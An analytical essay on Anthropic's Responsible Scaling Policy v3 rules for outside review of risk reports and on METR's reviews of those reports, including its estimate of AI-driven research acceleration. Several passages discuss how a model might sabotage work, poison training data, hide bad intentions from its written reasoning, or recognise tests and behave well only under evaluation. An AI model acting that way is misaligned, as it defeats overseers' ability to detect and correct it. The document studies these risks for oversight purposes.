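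Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause and moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the industry. Each Risk Report covers the main threats, the evidence about Anthropic's models, the protections in place, the risk that remains, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a model poses a significant risk, Anthropic has promised to acknowledge this even if other developers' models are just as dangerous.

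Risk Reports follow a schedule of three to six months that is separate from model releases. When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, for example in a system card. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats these analyses as separate from Risk Reports, and the rules on outside review apply only to Risk Reports.

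Since July 2026, a Risk Report has had to cover only the models in use on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report covered it, and any required review would start only then.

### The two conditions

In Section 3.6 of the policy, Anthropic says it "will work toward a practice" of getting comprehensive, public outside review of its Risk Reports. It calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work. The policy requires Anthropic to complete a full review, with at least one outside reviewer, "anytime a Risk Report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted".

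Anthropic alone decides whether the first condition is met, because a model counts as highly capable only "if we conclude" that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The policy does not specify who draws this conclusion, but it is presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), since they decide whether the risk assessment as a whole is adequate.

A report is significantly redacted if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can make this finding, so the chief executive cannot prevent a review by insisting that the cuts are minor. Employees who see the unredacted report can raise concerns but cannot make the finding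 themselves.

The condition about redaction is better protected than the one about capability, because the LTBT can settle only whether a report is too heavily redacted, not whether the model is highly capable.

Linking review to redaction makes some sense. If Anthropic publishes nearly everything, any researcher can check its reasoning, and the company can avoid a compulsory review by being more open. But perhaps nobody qualified will read a public report carefully, and ordinary readers cannot question the staff who wrote it. The definition also covers only information that Anthropic has cut from the public version. If staff never ran an important test, or left its results out of the full report, the report could be incomplete without being redacted.

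### Four possible reports

The table applies the two conditions to four invented reports.

| What the report covers and what the public version omits | Highly capable model? | Significantly redacted? | Review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that speed up research modestly; a few suppliers' names | No | No | No |
| The same models; most of the test results and the details of monitoring | No | Yes | No |
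| A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers; a few suppliers' names | Yes | No | No |
| The same model; most of the test results and the details of monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, readers have to trust Anthropic's conclusion that the models are below the threshold without seeing the evidence. If that conclusion is wrong, the models actually belong in the fourth case, and a reviewer with the full report might have noticed the mistake. The review requirement therefore cannot correct a mistaken finding that a model is not highly capable.

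Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, the LTBT has been able to request a review in any of the four cases.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic sets thresholds for four dangers, but only automated research counts towards the requirement for outside review. The other three are known chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, and misaligned AI systems that could carry out catastrophic sabotage.

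The threshold for new weapons is very high. Since May 2026, meeting it has required an AI system that can stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there are hundreds. With such a system, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could design and use a weapon with consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse.

If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them. It would not have to get an outside review, even if it cut most of the biological evidence from the public report. Such cuts are quite likely, because public safety is one of its stated reasons for redaction, and they would leave outside readers knowing least about a case where a mistake could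 kill millions of people.

Anthropic singles out automated research because it could make all the other threats develop very quickly. That is a good reason to require a review at that point, but it doesn't justify omitting one when a model becomes dangerous in another way.

### The promise in the table

The table of thresholds in Section 1 of the policy has a column for Anthropic's own plans. In the row on automated research, Anthropic says it will publish Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one qualified, candid and disinterested outsider. It does not mention redaction there.

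Read alone, this would require a review of every report that covers a highly capable model. In the third case above, where the public version omits only suppliers' names, the table would require a review but section 3.6 would not.

A footnote largely resolves the conflict in favour of section 3.6. It describes the column as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, to be read "as an overview, not as indicating any separate or additional plans". The RSO, whose duties include interpreting the policy, could therefore reasonably decide that a lightly redacted report needs no review. But few readers of the table would guess that the promise depended on redaction, and Anthropic kept the sentence through all four revisions. The difference may be small in practice, since a report on such an advanced model would probably contain a lot that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

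### The threshold for automated research

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models can cross this threshold in two ways. One is to become able to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would find that this had happened if all of the following were true:

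- It observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research.
- That rate is also double the fastest it has seen without such contributions, measured over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than, say, more staff or computing power.
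- If the trend continued, progress would be likely to speed up even more.

The policy gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit of it. Effective scale then grows 9-fold in one year (3 × 3) and 81-fold in two (9 × 9). Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one, so effective scale would have to grow about 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. If computing power still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year.

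This is a much higher threshold than doubling researchers' productivity, because people who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Version 3.0 was less clear. It counted a model as highly capable if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this might refer to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) ruled out that reading and introduced the two routes and the 81-fold example.

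In July Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest past rate to settle how to treat cases where AI tools were making a dramatic difference but overall progress was steady or slowing. Suppose computing power became scarce, and without AI tools the yearly increase would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold. If the tools kept it at 9-fold, they would have doubled the rate of progress, because 9 is 3 × 3. That would have satisfied the comparison in the April text. The July text would also require the increase to reach about 81-fold, so the model would not qualify as highly capable on this criterion.

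Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If the tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue as before. The threshold is a fair way to define a runaway process, but it makes less sense as a test for outside review. Anthropic also warns in the policy that highly capable systems might do much of the work behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A company could face the same problem while its overall progress was steady, and would then have good reason to want an independent opinion.

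Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether Anthropic had applied the threshold correctly. They would need to know how quickly its unreleased models were improving and have a good estimate of how quickly those models would have improved without AI's help. Anthropic has most of that information, but even its own staff can only estimate the rate of improvement without AI's help.

### Who can review a report

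Anthropic must choose reviewers with significant experience testing AI for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The reviewers should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's aims.

Reviewers also need a reason to be candid. For example, Anthropic says that a team whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on continued work with AI companies should not be a reviewer. Because of the word "entirely", an organisation that gets most of its income this way could still be eligible, but Anthropic would have to judge that it was likely to speak freely.

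The rules on conflicts of interest are more exact. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The policy defines this as a family or romantic relationship or a shared home, so it does not exclude friends and former colleagues.

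These rules do not mention donations. Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. A nonprofit that hopes for such gifts may have a reason to avoid offending Anthropic's staff even if it owns no shares in the company. The general requirement of candour could exclude such a nonprofit, but Anthropic and the LTBT would have to decide whether it does.

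### What reviewers see and publish

Reviewers get a much fuller report than the public does. Anthropic may withhold information from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it has said it will not cut material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. It also expects to spend some time answering their questions. But the procedure does not give reviewers access to the models or let them run their own tests, so they may be unable to find a mistake in how staff ran an experiment.

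The review must address:

- whether the report has enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning and analysis are
- which of its main claims the reviewer disagrees with, and why
- what else Anthropic could do to reduce the risks

The reviewer also describes the general nature of the redactions, without revealing what Anthropic removed, and considers whether the company's reasons for them are good. The reviewer must judge whether the redactions balance Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the removed material matters to a disagreement over the report's claims. This last judgment tells readers whether a dispute depends on evidence they cannot see.

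Anthropic asks reviewers to put all this in a public written report. They may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size, design or cost, but Anthropic otherwise promises not to restrict what they publish, including criticism of the Risk Report and of the company's conduct during the review. OpenAI gives its outside assessors a weaker right, because it reviews and approves what they publish. Anthropic's policy does not specify who decides whether a disputed detail is confidential.

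### Approval before review

Anthropic's chief executive and the RSO can approve the Risk Report, and any plans that depend on it, before outside reviewers have seen it. They do not have to send the report to the board and the LTBT until they have approved it. Anthropic then has one week to share it with outside reviewers, and asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it.

Suppose the executives approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the LTBT on 3 March. Anthropic could send it to the reviewer on 10 March and ask for comments by 9 April. By then, the company could have been acting on the executives' decision for more than five weeks. Most of the models in the report would also be in public use already, because those are the models Risk Reports mainly cover.

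The 30-day period is also only a request. Anthropic has promised to complete the review but has set no final date, and the procedure does not require the company to delay a release while the reviewer works.

The board and the LTBT may also finish considering a report before the outside review is complete, even when the report needs their approval because it relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. An outside opinion would be particularly useful to them in those cases. Anthropic says it will "try to work toward" completing outside reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may later require this, but it had not done so by July 2026.

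Once a review is finished, the policy does not require the company to answer it, follow its recommendations or reopen the decision.

### The revisions from April to July

This table lists the changes that matter for outside review.

| Version | In effect from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic adopts the two conditions and agrees to consult the board and the LTBT about reviewers |
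| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The LTBT can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for new biological weapons but leaves the review rules alone |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Anthropic raises the bar for "dramatic acceleration" and lets several reviewers divide a report between them |

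Version 3.2 made the most important change. If the LTBT asks, Anthropic "will conduct a public or private external review" of a Risk Report or part of one, such as the chapter on biological weapons. The LTBT does not have to show that a model is highly capable or that the report is heavily redacted. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave its board a similar power to call for audits, but OpenAI dropped that clause in 2025.

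Anthropic also agreed to brief the LTBT regularly on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analysis, which should help it decide when to request a review. The LTBT's power to approve reviewers stops executives from choosing a sympathetic one on their own. But the LTBT doesn't have to request reviews, and if it asks for a private one, the public may never learn what the reviewer found.

Version 3.4 clarified that different reviewers can review different parts of a report, as long as at least one of them sees each part. This makes it easier to find suitable reviewers, since few organisations know enough about biology, computer security and automated research to judge all three. However, it may also mean that nobody outside the company reads the whole report. One reviewer might accept the biology chapter and another the security chapter, but neither would be well placed to judge Anthropic's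 conclusion about the overall risk.

Two other changes in July affect how easily people can notice excessive redaction. Anthropic must now disclose each cut in the public version. But it has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, and the rest receive a version with minimal cuts. Fewer people can therefore compare the public report with the full one and raise concerns. Anthropic attributed this second change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth.

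### What replaced the expert-input clauses

Version 2's requirement to consult outside experts was easy to meet, but it applied to biological weapons as well as automated research, and the experts gave their input before executives decided.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to consult someone outside the company about a biological weapons assessment. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises only that it will "usually" seek outside feedback on a draft Risk Report and will include outside evaluations "as appropriate". Version 3.4 does not require outside consultation on a biological weapons assessment either. Anthropic also dropped its promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than the basic protections. It kept the yearly third-party check on whether it followed its own procedures.

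Version 3 requires far more thorough outside review than version 2 did. It guarantees reviewers access, the right to see the company's conclusion and the ability to publish, none of which version 2 guaranteed to the experts Anthropic consulted. But version 2's weaker requirement applied to every full assessment, while the new one applies only in rare cases, and usually after the decision. For a model that is dangerous in biology but not highly capable, the policy guarantees less outside involvement than before, unless the LTBT intervenes.

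### The dispute over the conditions

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its models did not yet require outside review, but that it was already piloting such reviews. METR later reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The dispute is therefore about why the company would not promise to continue outside review for models below the capability level that requires it.

Karnofsky called outside review "both high-stakes and experimental". Anthropic would share its secrets with an organisation and also give it the standing to criticise the company in public. Anthropic could not easily defend itself against an unreasonable reviewer without revealing private details. The company had almost no experience of such reviews and was still working out which organisations were independent enough. Government agencies were unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

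Karnofsky argued that by promising reviews only at a very high level of capability, Anthropic put itself under pressure to practise now and signalled to possible reviewers that their work would be in demand. He conceded that the threshold should ideally be "somewhat lower/earlier". He said this was partly because the team had not had time to refine it, and that a later version might change it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "Why would you ever not want external review?" He saw no obstacle to having every Risk Report reviewed, because the reports do not coincide with releases and cannot stop one. For the same reasons, the reviews seemed to him too late to be much use. He noted that six months is a long time when new models appear every two months, and that nothing in the policy acts as a gate before deployment.

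Karnofsky is right that a review can do damage without blocking a release, since a harsh verdict from a reviewer Anthropic chose would carry weight with the public and with its own employees. But reviews are largely meant to carry that weight, and Anthropic could respond to an unfair one by publishing a reply or asking a second reviewer to look at the disputed point. The shortage of suitable reviewers is a more serious problem. Anthropic could deal with it by promising a review of every Risk Report unless the LTBT found that no acceptable reviewer was available.

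Lack of time was a fair excuse in February, but Anthropic has since revised the threshold twice, and in July it made the "dramatic acceleration" condition harder to meet. The LTBT's new power partly makes up for this, but the automatic requirement begins no earlier than before.

Williams and Freund (2026), two researchers at GovAI, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they reacted rather negatively to the policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They welcomed the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of models that only Anthropic's staff use, and thought it better for the company to admit real constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. They still objected that outside review applies only "under narrow conditions", which leaves Anthropic "grading its own homework" for now.

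They also pointed out that the company could help create the reviewers it says are missing, because committing to work with them would be a credible sign of demand. Karnofsky makes nearly the same argument for the existing promise. But a nonprofit deciding whether to hire five reviewers would presumably want to know when the work will start, and that depends on a threshold Anthropic might cross next year or much later.

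Williams and Freund also describe how the threshold changed. Under version 2.2, the lower of two thresholds for automated research was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and a model that crossed it would have required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 kept only a threshold similar to the higher one. Anthropic could have required outside review at the lower threshold, which was much closer to what its models could do at the time.

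The rewrite weakens Anthropic's incentive to decide that a model is below a threshold. That incentive was strong when crossing a threshold could force a pause, but now the main consequence is often just a review. Some of the incentive remains because Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, for example if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The people whom such a delay would hurt still decide whether the model is highly capable.

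Other critics doubted that even an early review would matter. In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter noted that Anthropic must publish a judgment on whether the benefits of its models outweigh the risks, but the chief executive and the RSO do not have to follow it. A defender of the policy argued that Anthropic was helping to bring about third-party auditing and regulation, partly by enabling outsiders to comment publicly on safety cases. A critic replied that this still leaves the decision to Anthropic, and could not imagine the company holding back a model because an organisation such as METR called it too dangerous. In the critic's view, outside evaluators give Anthropic useful information and a reputation for caution without ever forcing it to make a sacrifice.

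The critics are right that no reviewer can stop a release under the policy. Public criticism can still make a bad decision more damaging to the company, particularly if employees and regulators take it seriously, but this depends on the company having to respond. Anthropic could promise to publish an answer to each of a reviewer's recommendations, as OpenAI did for many of the recommendations it received on gpt-oss. Readers could then see which advice the executives had rejected and why, and the next reviewer could check whether those reasons had held up.

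## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to November 2026

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's policy required none of this work. The first review took place under version 2.2 of the policy, which did not require such reviews. The later ones took place under version 3, which required them only under certain conditions. Anthropic did not consider those conditions met in February 2026, and in August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

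Nearly all the models were already in public use when METR reviewed the reports on them, so its criticism could affect only what Anthropic did next.

### The pilot review of October 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage people's work of its own accord and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It judged the risk very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

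Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on this argument, and METR did so in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A small METR team received a draft on 20 August and published its review on 28 October. The team saw the report with and without redactions, a critical review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

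METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that only the company could confirm. One was that no training had quietly reduced a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its step-by-step reasoning. Such a penalty could teach the model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, which would then look innocent whatever the model was doing.

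Anthropic at first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic. An outsider testing the finished model would probably not have found the mistake, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records of the model's training.

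The correction also supported METR's main objection. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned to hide bad aims by habit, without ever reasoning about them in writing. The model might also recognise a test without writing that down, which would make its good behaviour on Anthropic's tests weaker evidence than the company claimed. METR's third significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable.

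An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had since improved its report.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions, which were small and covered matters such as training data filtering and differences between model generations. METR found them reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked every cut. It recommended summarising some of the missing evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. Anthropic later wrote very similar questions about evidence, reasoning and redactions into its third policy.

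METR disclosed how much it had taken on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. To check the answers on the checklist, it arranged to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account did not substantially conflict with the company's answers. METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The review was much better suited to finding honest mistakes, because a developer could lie on the checklist or leave a damaging experiment out of the material it shared, and a single interview would be unlikely to expose either.

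### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026. On 12 March METR published two reviews, one of that version and one of a revision it had received on 3 March. METR recommended that readers use the first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it.

Publishing both was an improvement on the pilot. If a company fixes its argument during a review and the reviewer describes only the final text, readers cannot tell how good the company's first attempt was. The first attempt matters because many reports get no outside review.

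METR received the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It again disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's tests would detect bad behaviour in a model that recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate test recognition and hidden reasoning more deeply.

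METR added that it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR was right to count this evidence, but a reviewer working before the release would not have had it. With the same report and access, that reviewer might have reached a less favourable verdict, and only a verdict before the release could have delayed the model.

### The staff survey behind the February Risk Report

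METR's most critical review, published on 8 May 2026, concerned automated research. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

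The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. It explained why in two reviews, one of the original report and a second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that allowed for expected corrections.

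One problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, even though they saw a large risk that it soon would. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

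METR also worried that the survey's title and the label above its key question would nudge employees towards understating what the model could do. The title referred to ASL-4, and the label referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling ASL-4 "in or out", and METR thought it fair to tell employees what the survey was for.

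Five of the 16 initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but questioning only the people who give worrying answers tends to reduce the number of such answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

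One of the five never gave the lowest answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant problem with how the company had presented its evidence. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. Anthropic disclosed this only in correspondence with METR, not in the public report.

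METR worried less about the small sample than about the possibility that employees may be bad at judging how much AI helps them. Even a perfectly worded survey of hundreds of people would have had this problem. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of such judgments. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a new model could estimate the most it could do.

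The survey also addressed too narrow a question. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress well before full automation. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that automation of AI research would come before dangerous automation in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it.

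METR concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use had shown no sign of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

METR's grades don't fully convey this. METR reserved "critical" for flaws that would make it disagree with a report's conclusion. Because it had outside evidence for the conclusion, it rated the worst flaws only "significant". METR wrote that it would probably have asked for much more information without that evidence, and might have rated some of the flaws "critical".

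METR updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It dropped its objections to the miscounted answer and to the report's failure to mention that the software improvements were meant to be "modest", but kept its other objections and its verdict that the evidence was inadequate. The expected changes would make Anthropic's account of the survey more accurate without improving the survey itself.

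METR's criticism appeared about three months after Anthropic had used this evidence to place Opus 4.6 below one of its thresholds for automated research.

METR began on 6 March, when it received a private supplement to the report, including the survey questions and an internal review. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both finished versions on 27 April. METR took 39 days to draft its review of one section, even though it already knew the model well. A reviewer required by the policy would have been asked to comment within 30 days.

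### Two reviews of the August Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because the models had now mastered its best task-based tests.

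METR reviewed these two sections separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, drew on the eleven weeks METR staff had spent studying the company's research and on extensive private data they had seen.

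In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgments are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high.

Part of the dispute was about how Anthropic described its evidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software, and that AI had made research significantly faster but not twice as fast. The private version was less definite about the speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic considered it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though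 it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but did not show how close to two the company thought the speed-up might be. Only a reviewer with both the public and private versions could have noticed this.

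The August report also revealed a mistake that reviewers would find much harder to catch. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web put the number of these conversations at about 133 million. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months and, ai.rud.is reported, retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons. Even a specialist who read them closely would probably have missed the problem without also checking whether the classifiers were running, because Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote them.

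### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

Alongside the November review, METR published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's reviews had criticised an argument written by Anthropic, and in this study METR set out to answer the underlying question itself.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer. METR therefore relied on the company's measurements, although it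 could question the people who had made them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, published with one of Anthropic's models, was about 1.7. Data on newer internal models raised the figure and made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. Outsiders who track only public releases could not have done this analysis.

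The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. The interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for other choices in the analysis. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

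It was harder still to establish how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying many more ideas because AI saved a day or two of work on each. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, in keeping with its earlier doubts about such surveys. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

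Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered the central finding significant despite these limits and noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on more open-ended work could be slower.

### Whether the policy's threshold had been crossed

The finding is directly relevant to Anthropic's policy, under which a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress would make its models count as highly capable. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on a reading of METR's assessment and the policy, the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

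METR's central estimates do not clearly support that conclusion. The policy compares the current rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), less than a doubling. If progress is three times as fast as before, the same calculation gives about 2.1.

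The policy also requires the current rate to be double the fastest earlier rate. METR's baseline is a 19-month period that, as Brinsa notes, included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. A faster baseline would make the acceleration look smaller. However, the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company could reasonably conclude that it had reached the threshold before the measured rate doubled.

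The question is therefore close, and it matters because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a compulsory outside review. The policy leaves the conclusion to Anthropic, so METR's opinion does not settle it. In a letter of 4 December to a committee of the British House of Commons, Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White did not say whether Anthropic considered the threshold crossed.

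### What Anthropic could remove from METR's reports

Anthropic had some control over the publication of METR's work each time. The table sets out the terms that METR disclosed.

| METR's publication | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Check the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Redact the text or veto publication | Made no redactions |
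| Misalignment, October 2026 | Redact the text or veto publication | Made no redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

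Anthropic has not vetoed any review that METR has publicly disclosed, but readers might never have known if it had blocked one entirely. That risk was lower in May 2026 because Anthropic had let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

When METR evaluated models before release, Anthropic had more say over the wording than it did in METR's reviews of its risk reports, which came later. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text for the company's system card. This work came early enough to inform the release, but readers could not see what Anthropic had changed.

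The acceleration assessment was the first of these publications in which redaction seriously limited what readers could check. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose when a cut affected a finding. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. According to Mowshowitz, these included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have METR's conclusion that there is no obvious obstacle to faster progress but not its reasoning.

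METR wrote, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts with the same material might have reached a different figure. In the pilot, by contrast, Anthropic had made its case public except for a small part that was redacted.

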